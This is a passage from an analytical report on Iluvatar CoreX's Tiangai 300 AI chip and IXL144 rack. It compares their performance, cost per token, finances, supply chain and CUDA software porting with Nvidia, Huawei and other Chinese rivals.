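Other Chinese chips have a stronger training record. These are the largest 2026 examples for Huawei and Moore Threads, with Iluvatar's two claims for comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Work done | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing4.1-Preview, China Telecom | 285 billion | Training | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C |
| A DeepSeek model, Huawei-led team | 1.6 trillion | Post-training of all parameters | About 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C |
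| MoE-236B, Moore Threads | 236 billion | Training from scratch | Moore Threads GPUs, number not stated |
| Qwen3-32B, Iluvatar | 32 billion | Demonstration | 8 Tiangai 300 cards |
| Unnamed model, Iluvatar | About 1 trillion | Reinforcement learning, estimate only | 1,024 Tiangai 300 cards |

China Telecom's run is the best evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* reports that the run used no Nvidia GPUs. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of that size would stop about four times a day, so the operators must have had a way to recover. The researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the Ascend 910C. That is sensible for a company committed to Huawei, but it makes the run less informative for a developer who wants to move an existing design from Nvidia unchanged.

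The Huawei-led project is closer to what Iluvatar has estimated, with a similar number of chips and a larger model. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the account to the Shenzhen government. 证券时报's *国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练* had reported what is probably the same project a day earlier. Post-training updates a model after it has learned from its main body of text, and normally uses far fewer tokens. The project therefore shows that about 1,000 Chinese chips can hold and update a model of this size, but not that they could have trained it from scratch.

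Moore Threads has published more about how its clusters behave. In a company statement carried by 新浪网's *WAIC 2026* (2026), it says that its clusters keep up to 95% of ideal speed as they grow, spend over 90% of their time on useful training, and produce loss curves that closely follow those of mainstream international cards. These are the vendor's own figures, but they cover communication, failures and numerical accuracy, which Iluvatar's one-server result leaves open. The second figure also gives a scale for judging step-time variation, since a cluster can lose almost 10% of its time and still meet it.

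None of the reports by 网易, 快科技, 雷峰网 and ServerNews names a large model trained on Tiangai 300 cards. The chip had been on the market for only about three months by the media day, so a long training run might not have finished. ServerNews reports that Iluvatar is deploying tens of thousands of the cards, which would be enough for a big training cluster if one customer had a large share.

网易 reports that Iluvatar also says the Tiangai 300 can train a model together with H100s and H200s. This would suit a company that already owns Nvidia cards and can't easily buy more. The software would have to give each type of card a share of the work that matches its speed, and the Nvidia and Iluvatar cards would have to produce closely matching numerical results. If the Tiangai 300 really is 1.33 times as fast as an H100 and both received equal shares, the Tiangai 300s would be idle for a quarter of every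 step.

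## Whether whole racks and cost per token matter more than one card

The H200 had been on the market for about two years when Iluvatar launched the Tiangai 300, and Nvidia had long since moved on to newer chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* argues that another Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, would have been competitive in 2023 but is far behind Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The same reasoning applies to a chip that equals the H200.

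### Nvidia's generations since the H200

Nvidia gives these figures, per GPU, for the H200 and its successors:

| GPU | Generation | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other GPUs | Start of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Spring 2024 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | Around the start of 2025 |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | Second half of 2025 |
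| Rubin | Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | Planned for the second half of 2026 |

In January 2026 Nvidia said Rubin was in full production. On that schedule, buyers in late 2026 can get Blackwell in volume and the first Rubin systems. A Rubin GPU could read 40 GB of active weights in 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 milliseconds for an H200.

Nvidia reported that in the April 2025 round of MLPerf Inference, a public benchmark, eight B200s had about three times the throughput of eight H200s on the interactive version of Llama 2 70B. It also reported that a GB200 NVL72 rack had up to 30 times the throughput of an eight-card H200 server on the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, so its throughput per GPU was up to about 3.3 times as high.

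At INESA's ratio of 1.05, a buyer would need almost three Tiangai 300s to replace one B200. The gap per rack is similar. The NVL72 in the MLPerf test did the work of about 240 H200s, compared with 76 or 151 for Iluvatar's 144-GPU cabinet, depending on whether each card carries two GPUs or one. This estimate is crude because it combines results from different models and assumes that linking the Tiangai GPUs brings no extra gain.

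### Iluvatar's roadmap

Iluvatar doesn't intend to stop at the H200. Its January 2026 roadmap names four architectures after stars of the Big Dipper:

| Architecture | Goal | Roadmap date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianshu (天枢) | Surpass Hopper | 2025 | Tiangai 300 launched in July 2026 |
| Tianxuan (天璇) | Match Blackwell | 2026 | No product in the coverage of the rack or the media day |
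| Tianji (天玑) | Surpass Blackwell | 2026 | No product in the same coverage |
| Tianquan (天权) | Surpass Rubin | 2027 | Not yet due |

The Tiangai 300 arrived more than six months after the date for its architecture. The dates may refer to finished designs rather than products on sale, so Iluvatar could still be on time. But if later products take as long to follow their designs, the two Blackwell competitors would go on sale in 2027 and the Rubin competitor in 2028. Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra, a faster version of Rubin, in 2027.

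The step to Blackwell is also much larger than the lead Iluvatar has shown so far. A card would need nearly three times the Tiangai 300's throughput to equal a B200 on the MLPerf workload. Iluvatar has moved faster with complete systems. In July, 钛媒体 reported that the company was still adapting the Tiangai 300 to rack-scale systems, and Iluvatar exhibited one in October.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need many linked chips

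A rack can be worth more than the same cards used separately, because large mixture-of-experts models run better when software spreads their experts across many cards, as DeepSeek found with 8 and 64 cards. The earlier example model has a trillion 8-bit weights, 40 billion of them active, and 256 experts in each of its 60 layers. Each card holds 32 experts per layer when the model runs on eight cards, but only four when it runs on 64.

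The drawback of using 64 cards is heavier traffic in each layer's two exchanges, because a token's eight experts are nearly always on other cards. If each card serves 128 users and each vector has 7,000 two-byte numbers, a card sends about 13.5 MB in each direction per layer. That takes 30 microseconds over a link as fast as NVLink (450 GB/s), but far longer over a 50 GB/s network between servers.

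The table gives the minimum times for one decode step on cards with the H200's speed, leaving out the caches:

| Arrangement | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Exchanges | Tokens per second per card, with perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cards in one server | 26 ms | 5.2 ms | 2 ms | 4,900 |
| 64 cards in 8 servers, ordinary network | 3.3 ms | 5.2 ms | 29 ms | 4,400 |
| 64 cards, all closely linked | 3.3 ms | 5.2 ms | 4 ms | 24,700 |

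The same cards produce about five times as many tokens when fast links connect all 64. Each card also has more memory left for serving users, because the weights take up 125 GB in the first arrangement and 16 GB in the other two.

Good software partly makes up for an ordinary network. DeepSeek's models restrict each token to experts on a few servers, and the software can send the vectors out at 8 bits. With a limit of four servers, these two measures would cut the 29 milliseconds to about 11 and raise output to roughly 11,000 tokens per second per card, which is still less than half of what the closely linked cards achieve. A single-card benchmark would not show any of these differences.

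### The IXL144 rack

Iluvatar's rack-scale system is the Tiangai 300 IXL144, first exhibited on 12 October 2026 at the China International Industry Fair in Shanghai. 网易 reports that the cabinet holds 144 GPUs and 18 general-purpose processors, and that each GPU can read and write the others' memory directly. Its 10.1 TB of memory could hold ten copies of the trillion-parameter model.

Keeping everything in one cabinet helps keep links short enough for copper. In *怎么一窝蜂就来了这么多“超节点”？*, on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, 梁卡尔 (2026) puts the stable range of a copper link at about three metres. Optical links reach tens of metres but are still expensive.

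If Iluvatar reaches its target of cutting each transfer between chips from 3–5 microseconds to 1, the 120 transfers per token in a 60-layer model would take 0.24 to 0.48 milliseconds less. In the closely linked arrangement above, a step takes about 9 milliseconds if the transfers do not overlap with computation, so this would shorten the step by 3% to 5%.

网易's article on the rack also gives a delay of about 100 nanoseconds per hop, a tenth of the target. The two figures probably measure different things. A hop crosses one link or switch, while a full transfer also includes starting the task and moving data in and out of memory.

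The evidence for Iluvatar's statements about the rack varies considerably:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| 144 GPUs, 18 processors and 10.1 TB in one cabinet | Hardware on display |
| About 100 nanoseconds per hop | Company specification |
| 15% more effective bandwidth in an expert exchange | Result for a reference design in one scenario |
| 1 microsecond per transfer | Target |
| Suitable for existing machine rooms | Depends on the room's power, floor strength and cooling |
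| 40% lower cost per token | Calculation |

None of these figures gives the speed of a model running on all 144 GPUs, which a buyer of the whole rack would most want to know.

The condition about machine rooms is hard to meet. 梁卡尔 puts the limit for a conventional air-cooled cabinet at 10 to 15 kilowatts. If each of the 144 GPUs used only 350 watts, half an H200's maximum, the GPUs alone would need about 50 kilowatts. An ordinary room could not cool the cabinet without changes, even if the cabinet has ordinary dimensions.

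Iluvatar also calls the IXL144 the densest single-cabinet GPU system in the industry. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside scaleX640* describes a 640-accelerator rack from the Chinese company Sugon, and Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster B300 2OU Systems* (2025) lists a rack with 144 of Nvidia's B300s. Iluvatar's claim could still be true if Sugon's accelerators don't count as GPUs and Supermicro's rack doesn't count as a single system, since its B300s are in servers of eight, with NVLink only inside each server. Density is a poor guide to performance. A GB300 NVL72 has half as many GPUs as the IXL144 but about twice the memory (72 × 288 GB = 20.7 TB).

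### Rival Chinese chips and racks

Huawei publishes the figures that Iluvatar leaves out. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the planned figures for the Ascend 950. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, gives the figures for the Ascend 960DT.

| Card | Peak arithmetic at 8 bits | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 teraflops | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 |
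| Tiangai 300 | Undisclosed | 144 GB | Undisclosed | July 2026 |
| Ascend 950PR, for prefill | 1,000 teraflops | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | First quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT, for decode and training | 1,000 teraflops | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2,000 teraflops | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | First quarter of 2027 |

Epoch AI notes that the two 950 models share the same computing die and differ in their memory. Huawei may have missed its target for arithmetic, since 半呆君 puts the finished 950DT at 804 teraflops. On paper, the 950DT trails the H200 in both arithmetic and bandwidth. If the Tiangai 300 equals the H200, it is probably faster than the 950DT for many inference workloads.

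That lead could be brief. Huawei's 960DT would have the same arithmetic speed as the H200 and twice its memory and bandwidth. Huawei says development is three quarters ahead of plan.

Huawei's main argument, however, is the size of its systems. A petaflop in this table is 1,000 teraflops:

| System | Linked chips | Peak arithmetic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 petaflops at 16 bits | On sale |
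| Iluvatar IXL144 | 144 | Undisclosed | Exhibited in October 2026 |
| T-Head AL128 with Zhenwu M890 | 128 | Not given | Available through Alibaba's public cloud |
| Moore Threads | 256 | Not given | Presented in July 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 petaflops at 16 bits | In use |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 1,024 | 1,000 petaflops at 8 bits | In commercial use |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 4,096 | 8,000 petaflops at 8 bits | Planned for mid-2027 |

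TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* compares Huawei's CloudMatrix with Nvidia's NVL72. The CloudMatrix uses 5.3 times as many chips to get 1.7 times the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it needs nearly four times as much power. A company can therefore make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, if it can afford the chips and the electricity.

Large systems also need a lot of optical equipment. According to the press release in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), the Atlas 960 uses 5,500 new optical engines in place of 48,000 conventional modules and saves over 550 kilowatts. That saving is about 134 watts per accelerator, or a fifth of an H200's maximum power.

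Huawei's plans have shrunk since 2025, when it announced 8,192 chips for the Atlas 950 and 15,488 for the Atlas 960. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* still gives 8,192 as the maximum, spread over 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres. The machine Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips and, at 64 per compute cabinet, is much less dense than the IXL144.

Alibaba's T-Head takes an approach closer to Iluvatar's. 陈 (2026) reports in *从秀单卡到建体系，WAIC 见证国产算力系统性进化* that T-Head's AL128 puts 128 Zhenwu M890 chips in one cabinet with delays of around 100 nanoseconds, comparable to Iluvatar's figure. Alibaba Cloud describes the cabinet as double-width, with up to 350 kilowatts of power for 128 to 144 GPUs. ServerNews calls a newer T-Head chip, the Zhenwu V900, the most powerful in China, but gives no figures for comparing it with the Tiangai 300.

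Huawei is also ahead in deployment. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 systems with the Ascend 910C are in use. An AI-generated article, 金融界's *天数智芯展出天垓300IXL144，该方案单柜集成144颗GPU与18颗CPU* (2026), says that only Nvidia has deployed such systems commercially at large scale worldwide. Both can be true if most of Huawei's customers are in China.

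The practical gain from a linked system is less certain. Huawei gave two estimates on the same day for training clusters of 100,000 cards. 李 reports that useful arithmetic rises from 20% of the peak to 35%, a factor of 1.75. 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, reports a factor of 2.75 from a simulation, along with the statement that communication takes up over 40% of training time in conventional clusters. If communication took up 43% of the time, removing all of it would raise output by a factor of 1.75, which is consistent with the "over 40%" figure. A factor of 2.75 would require communication to take up 64% of the time, or savings from another source.

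### The claim of 40% lower cost per token

Iluvatar calculates that the IXL144 produces a million "effective" tokens for about 40% less than mainstream international systems. Cost per token is a better measure than speed for a company that sells a model's output, since it includes the price of the hardware. For one card and its share of the rack, it is

(K/Y + 8,760 × W × e + M) ÷ (31.5 × R × u)

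where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 31.5 the number of seconds in millions. The example values below are invented, though plausible for an H200:

| Input | Example, H200 | Public figure for the IXL144 |
|---|---|---|
| K, equipment price per card | $40,000 | None |
| Y, years in service | 4 | None |
| W, power including cooling | 1.5 kW | None |
| e, electricity price per kWh | $0.08 | None |
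| M, yearly operation and maintenance | $1,500 | None |
| R, tokens per second when busy | 2,000 | None for the rack; 1.05 times the H200 per card |
| u, share of capacity in use | 50% | None |

The H200 then costs $10,000 a year in equipment, $1,051 in electricity and $1,500 in operation. It produces about 31.5 billion tokens, which comes to $0.40 per million. If a Tiangai 300 has 1.05 times the throughput and the same power and operating costs, its cost per token compares with the H200's as follows:

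| Price of the Tiangai 300 | 40% in use | 50% in use | 65% in use | 80% in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 19% higher | 5% lower | 27% lower | 40% lower |
| $30,000 | 5% lower | 24% lower | 41% lower | 52% lower |
| $20,000 | 28% lower | 43% lower | 56% lower | 64% lower |

Iluvatar's speed advantage accounts for only 5 percentage points. The rest has to come from a lower price, fuller use or both. At equal use, the card would have to cost about 46% less than an H200. At an equal price, it would have to be busy 79% of the time while the H200 was busy 50%. Either is possible, but a buyer can't rely on the difference in use, because use depends largely on how many customers the operator has, and an H200 in the same data centre could serve them too.

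Electricity has little effect on the result. Doubling the Tiangai 300's power would raise its cost per token by only 8% at an equal price. According to 梁卡尔, a rack-scale system can draw 400 kilowatts and cost several hundred million yuan. At half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 1.75 million yuan a year, while even a purchase price of 200 million yuan, spread over four years, comes to 50 million a year. This agrees with the view in 网易's media-day report that the cost of a token depends largely on equipment spending and effective throughput.

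The choice of baseline could matter more than any of these inputs. 网易 and 金融界 don't name the "mainstream international" system. Suppose the baseline is an H200 server, and a B200 produces three times as many tokens as an H200 for twice the yearly cost. B200 tokens would then be 33% cheaper than H200 tokens, and IXL144 tokens would be only 10% cheaper than B200 tokens. If the baseline is a Blackwell rack, Iluvatar's claim is far stronger, and would imply either a very low price or a system much faster than its single-card results suggest.

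Iluvatar also needs to define "effective". It may count only tokens that arrive within a promised response time, in which case the result depends on the limit Iluvatar chose. Customers could calculate cost per token themselves if they had a price, a power figure and a measured throughput at a stated speed per user.

### Buyers who do not need a rack

Many customers will never need a cabinet of 144 GPUs. 梁卡尔 reports that some in the industry criticise rack-scale systems as an arms race, because most commercial uses need only 8 to 16 cards. These buyers care more about price and whether a card suits their work than about its technical approach. They test it with their own models, check that the supplier can keep delivering, and then compare total cost of ownership. The main customers for Chinese inference chips are state-backed organisations, telecom operators, and finance, energy and transport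 companies that need to keep data on their own premises.

According to 网易, one of Iluvatar's customers, the industrial automation company 中控技术, has set up a 27-billion-parameter language model on two Tiangai cards. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 27 GB. Such a customer gains nothing from a link between 144 GPUs and might not use a Blackwell card's extra speed. Even a trillion-parameter model fits on one server of eight Tiangai 300s, with 152 GB left for caches, although it would run less efficiently than on a rack.

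For these buyers, the H200 is a sensible comparison and the price of a card matters more than its generation. They also pay more per token than a busy cloud company does. In the example above, a million tokens from a $40,000 Tiangai 300 cost $1.90 if the card is in use 10% of the time and $0.38 if it is in use 50% of the time. Customers who can send their data to the cloud can avoid that extra cost by renting part of a rack, as Alibaba now allows with the AL128, or by paying only for tokens. The case for buying a few affordable cards is therefore strongest where the data has to stay on site.

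## Whether Iluvatar can make, sell and support the chip in volume

Iluvatar's latest accounts run to 30 June 2026, less than three weeks before it launched the Tiangai 300, so they show the company's size but not how well the chip is selling.

Iluvatar CoreX had revenue of 945.7 million yuan in the first half of 2026, up 191.6% from a year earlier. More than 90% of the increase came from the Zhikai inference line, where revenue rose from 87.0 million to 654.2 million yuan. The Tiangai line brought in 261.9 million yuan, 38% more than in the first half of 2025 but a third less than in the second half of that year. Tiangai revenue may have fallen because customers were waiting for the new card, or because Iluvatar put scarce parts into Zhikai products.

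### A profit from shares

The company also reported a net profit of 106.3 million yuan, after losing just over a billion in 2025. The profit depends on a 760.2 million yuan investment gain, nearly all of it from shares in SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi), a chip-packaging company. Iluvatar bought the shares for 100 million yuan and has not sold them. Before the results came out, Lee pointed out in *700 million yuan paper profit underpins turnaround* that one can learn little about the chip business from such a gain.

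Without the gain, Iluvatar would have lost 654 million yuan. That loss also included unusual items. The company lost 171 million yuan selling server components to customers for a small fraction of what it had paid, 96 million on exchange rates and 72 million writing down unfinished stock. Without these items, staff share awards and listing costs, the loss falls to about 175 million yuan, compared with about 295 million a year earlier. The chip business is therefore getting closer to breaking even, but it still needs outside money.

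Some of its Chinese rivals are larger:

| Company | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Growth in a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 5,996 million yuan | 108% | Profit of 2,166 million, without one-off items |
| Biren | 1,236 million yuan | 1,998% | Loss of 377 million |
| Iluvatar | 946 million yuan | 192% | Profit of 106 million, including the gain on shares |

Cambricon has more than six times Iluvatar's revenue and makes a real profit, so it can pay suppliers in advance from its earnings. The Cambricon figures come from Internet Info Agency's *Cambricon H1 2026 Revenue Hits RMB 5.996 Billion, Up 108% YoY* (2026), and the Biren figures come from Biren's interim results.

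### Shipments and market share

Iluvatar shipped 7,800 GPU products in 2022 and 16,800 in 2024, according to a company press release, Barchart's *Iluvatar CoreX's Hong Kong IPO*. Iluvatar CoreX gives only growth rates for 2025: 168.5% overall, 131.5% for Tiangai and 194.8% for Zhikai. Only one split of the 2024 total fits all three rates, which makes it possible to work out the numbers for each line:

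| Year | Tiangai | Zhikai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | about 9,800 | 16,800 |
| 2025 | about 16,200 | about 28,900 | about 45,100 |

Dividing each line's 2025 revenue by these numbers gives an average price of about 36,000 yuan for a Tiangai and 11,700 yuan for a Zhikai. The Zhikai price is close to the broker Huatai Securities' estimate of 12,000 yuan, reported by Reuters in The Standard. The split is therefore probably about right.

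These sales made Iluvatar a very small supplier in 2024. Chen's *Iluvvatar makes GPU microchops* cites a forecast in the company's listing document that puts the Chinese market at 217.5 billion yuan that year. Iluvatar's revenue of 539.5 million yuan was about 0.25% of that. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 1.6 million general-purpose GPUs sold in China, which gives Iluvatar a share of about 1% by units. The share by units is higher because Iluvatar's products were much cheaper than the average.

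Nvidia sold nearly 2 million chips in China in the same year, according to the research firm IDC. That is well over 100 for every chip Iluvatar sold. The comparison is rough because IDC's figure for Nvidia alone is larger than Frost & Sullivan's for the whole market, so the research firms must define the market differently. But no plausible definition would bring Iluvatar's volume close to Nvidia's.

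Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's share of the Chinese market has since effectively fallen to zero, The Standard reports. Chinese makers took nearly 41% of the country's AI accelerator server market in 2025, according to the same report, and TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. Much of the demand for domestic chips has gone to Huawei. Huawei says more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C systems are in use, which would contain at least 384,000 chips if each system has the full 384. Iluvatar had shipped only about 81,000 products of all kinds by the end of 2025.

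### How many of the cards are Tiangai 300s

ServerNews reported in October that Iluvatar was deploying tens of thousands of Tiangai 300s. Iluvatar's interim results give no order book or shipment figure for the card, and a deployment that large is hard to reconcile with forecasts of the company's sales.

Huatai expected Iluvatar to ship over 100,000 chips in 2026, 139% more than in 2025, and to bring in 3.04 billion yuan in revenue. Subtracting first-half revenue leaves about 2.1 billion yuan for the second half. If all of that came from the Tiangai 300, Iluvatar would sell 58,000 cards at the average price of an older Tiangai, 21,000 at 100,000 yuan each, or fewer than 8,000 at $40,000, the price assumed for an H200 in the earlier cost example. Zhikai products will also account for a large share of the revenue. Selling tens of thousands of Tiangai 300s in 2026 would therefore require a low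 price or much higher revenue than Huatai expected in June, before the card came out. The deployment could also continue into 2027, or the number could include other Iluvatar products.

The largest known prospective order is mostly for inference. In June, The Standard reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was negotiating to buy Iluvatar chips and that sources expected at least 50,000 to be delivered that year, though the terms were not final. *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* (Lv and Chen, 2026) reported that the talks covered both Zhikai and Tiangai products. If all 50,000 were Zhikai chips at Huatai's price, the order would be worth 600 million yuan. A few thousand Tiangai 300s could add a comparable amount, so Iluvatar's revenue depends more on the mix of chips than on the total number.

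Such an order would change Iluvatar's customer base. One of the sources said the company had until then mainly supplied government procurement projects. Five unnamed customers provided 43.0% of its revenue in 2025, and the largest alone provided 16.1%. Iluvatar's figure of more than 380 customers includes everyone it has ever served, so it does not show how many are still buying.

### Who makes the chip

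Iluvatar designs chips but owns no factory. Its annual report lists its suppliers by type, such as foundries, packaging firms and memory makers, but doesn't name them. Neither the report's supplier section nor the interim results identifies the Tiangai 300's manufacturer or manufacturing process.

American rules limit where Iluvatar can have such a chip made. They apply to foreign foundries because advanced chip production everywhere depends on American equipment and software. A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC needs an American licence to make a chip for a Chinese customer if the chip's total processing performance is 4,800 or more. The H200's is 15,832. Since January 2025, foundries have also had to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless an approved company vouches for it or it has fewer than about 30 billion transistors. The H200 has 80 billion, so a chip that matches it is very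 unlikely to fall below either threshold.

Chen writes that the American measures of late 2024 effectively cut Chinese AI chip companies off from TSMC, and that many of them turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC is therefore the most likely manufacturer, but Iluvatar has not confirmed this. Iluvatar could also be using a stock of chips that TSMC made before the cut-off, though that would be odd for a flagship launched about 20 months later.

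According to Chen, sanctions limit SMIC to a process of about 7 nanometres (nm), while TSMC makes the H200 on a denser one. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, fits 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, the H200's 80 billion would take up about 1,220 square millimetres, but a lithography machine can print only about 858 square millimetres at a time. A 7 nm design with as many transistors as the H200 would therefore need at least two chips, although a more efficient design might need fewer transistors. Evidence from Iluvatar's rack also suggests that each card carries two chips.

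Making larger chips, or more of them, uses more of a foundry's output. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 89 chips of 610 square millimetres. If half of them work, each wafer supplies enough for 22 two-chip cards, and 50,000 cards take about 2,250 wafers. If only 30% work, the same number of cards takes about 3,750 wafers. These yields are hypothetical, but they show why yield would matter to Iluvatar. In April 2026 the company signed an agreement on yield and efficiency with 联动科技, a maker of chip-testing equipment, according to 证券时报.

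Iluvatar may find it harder to get those wafers than to pay for them. SMIC can't buy more of the most advanced equipment, and Chen writes that its few 7 nm slots usually go to larger customers such as Huawei. Demand has risen further since then. SMIC's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 passed $3 billion, which the company attributed to AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). TrendForce sees China's advanced foundry and packaging industry maturing, which should eventually help Iluvatar, though not much if larger customers reserve the new capacity first.

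### Packaging and design software

Iluvatar has already lost a supplier once. According to the AI-generated timeline accompanying Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025), a disruption to chip packaging, which joins finished chips to each other and to their memory, lasted from November 2024 to February 2025, when the company moved to another supplier. Iluvatar still told shareholders that no shortage in 2025 had materially affected its business. Both accounts can be true, because shipments rose strongly that year.

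Iluvatar owns 0.27% of SJSemi, which gives it no control it could use to secure packaging capacity. Iluvatar describes the stake as an investment in a growing industry.

American restrictions also covered the software that engineers use to design chips. Caixin reports that Iluvatar faced uncertainty over its main American suppliers between May and July 2025, during a ban that Washington later relaxed. Iluvatar decided to prioritize suppliers from other countries. Changing design tools would not stop production of a finished chip, but it could delay the Blackwell competitors on Iluvatar's roadmap.

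### Where the memory comes from

Iluvatar has not said what type of memory the Tiangai 300 uses or who makes it. The card probably needs roughly 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and designers normally reach that speed with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor and connected to it by thousands of very short wires. A common stack holds 24 GB, so 144 GB would take six stacks, or three for each chip on a two-chip card.

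Three companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the US government restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea with American technology. A Chinese designer can use stock from before the restrictions, buy from a Chinese manufacturer that is still catching up, or look for memory the rules don't cover. Iluvatar has not disclosed which of these it relies on.

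Iluvatar would need about 300,000 memory stacks to make 50,000 cards. A stockpile could cover a launch and some early orders but be too small for years of sales. If Iluvatar later switched to slower memory, cards from different batches might perform differently. A buyer who relies on the INESA test's ratio of 1.05 would need to know that the cards on sale have the same memory as the ones INESA tested.

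### The July share placement

Iluvatar's spending plans suggest that it expects parts to be its main constraint. On 13 July 2026, six days before the launch, it completed a sale of 14.86 million new shares at HK$476 each, 15% below the last closing price before the deal. The sale raised about HK$7.03 billion after costs. *Kirkland Represents Iluvatar CoreX on its HK$7.07 Billion H-Share Placing* (2026), published by Iluvatar's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes it as the largest such placing by a semiconductor company in Hong Kong since the start of the year.

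About 60% of the money, or HK$4.22 billion, is for buying critical materials and parts and securing their supply. About 15% is for improving existing products and developing the next ones, according to 证券时报. When Iluvatar listed on the stock market six months earlier, it planned to spend 80% of the proceeds on research, development and commercialisation, according to Caixin. Lee reports that the company attributed the change to rising demand and tight supplies of components such as memory, which force it to buy in advance.

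HK$4.22 billion is about 3.6 billion yuan, more than four times Iluvatar's cost of goods sold in the first half of 2026. If the parts for one Tiangai 300 cost 50,000 yuan (an invented figure), the money would buy parts for about 73,000 cards. Iluvatar can use it to pay early for manufacturing slots or restricted memory when either becomes available, but the money can't create those slots or make the memory legal to buy.

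The company had begun stockpiling before the placement. During the first half, its inventories rose from 710 million to 1,968 million yuan, and its short-term prepayments and other receivables rose from 630 million to 1,942 million. Together, these increases equal almost all of the 2,786 million yuan in cash that its operations used. Stockpiles protect against a shortage, but a company that releases a new generation every year or two can also be left with parts for products that no longer sell. The 72 million yuan write-down in the first half followed a change in Iluvatar's market and product strategy.

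### What moving from CUDA involves

Most AI software was first written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a customer may have to adapt its software to run models on the Tiangai 300. The closer the customer's own code is to the hardware, the more work this takes.

Many developers never write CUDA. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls a ready-made routine for each operation. On an Nvidia card, for example, PyTorch calls Nvidia's routine for multiplying matrices. To move a standard model to Iluvatar's chip, the developer installs a version of PyTorch that calls Iluvatar's routines, then loads the same weights. The move is quick if Iluvatar has written every routine the model needs. Iluvatar says its open-source community, DeepSpark, has adapted more than 650 models. 证券时报 also reports that Iluvatar supported Tencent's Hy3 the day Tencent released it in July.

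Hand-written kernels are harder to port. A kernel is a small program that runs on thousands of the GPU's threads at once, and companies write their own when the standard routines are too slow. Iluvatar says its 2025 software platform is natively compatible with mainstream GPU programming models and can move such code within minutes. But a kernel that compiles may still run slowly. FlashAttention-3, for example, is fast on an H200 partly because it uses instructions that Nvidia introduced with Hopper. On a different chip, an engineer has to find different block sizes and a different order of work that keep the tensor units busy.

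The customer must then check the results. Two correct kernels can give slightly different answers because computers round after each step. In 16-bit FP16 arithmetic, adding 1 to 2,048 twice leaves 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. Adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. Engineers therefore set a tolerance for each operation instead of requiring identical outputs, then test whether the whole model still answers questions as well as before. For training, they also compare the loss curves.

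Tuning comes last and can take the longest. Engineers time each operation, find the slowest, and change kernels, number formats, batch sizes or how the model is split between cards.

Iluvatar has published figures for several of these tasks:

| Task | Without agents | With agents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an application | Usually within hours | Not given | 雷峰网 |
| Tuning an application | Several days to a week | Not given | 雷峰网 |
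| Setting up a service with PD separation | About 1 hour | 20 minutes, two inputs | 雷峰网 |
| The same task in another account | 1 hour | 10 minutes, one step | 网易 |
| Tuning one large model | 7 days | Under 2 hours | 网易 |
| Adapting and tuning one mainstream model | 10 person-days | One person, in hours | 网易 |

The disagreement over how long it takes to set up a service makes little practical difference, since a customer saves either 40 or 50 minutes on a job it does occasionally. Cutting tuning from seven days to two hours would matter far more.

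网易 adds that tuning nearly doubled performance on the task, with the same hardware, model and precision. Before tuning, the software was getting only about half of what the hardware could deliver. One example can't establish whether that is typical, but if it is, a customer who moves an application within hours and doesn't tune it further could get roughly half an H200's throughput from a card that matches the H200 in a well-tuned test. The benchmark ratio describes performance after tuning.

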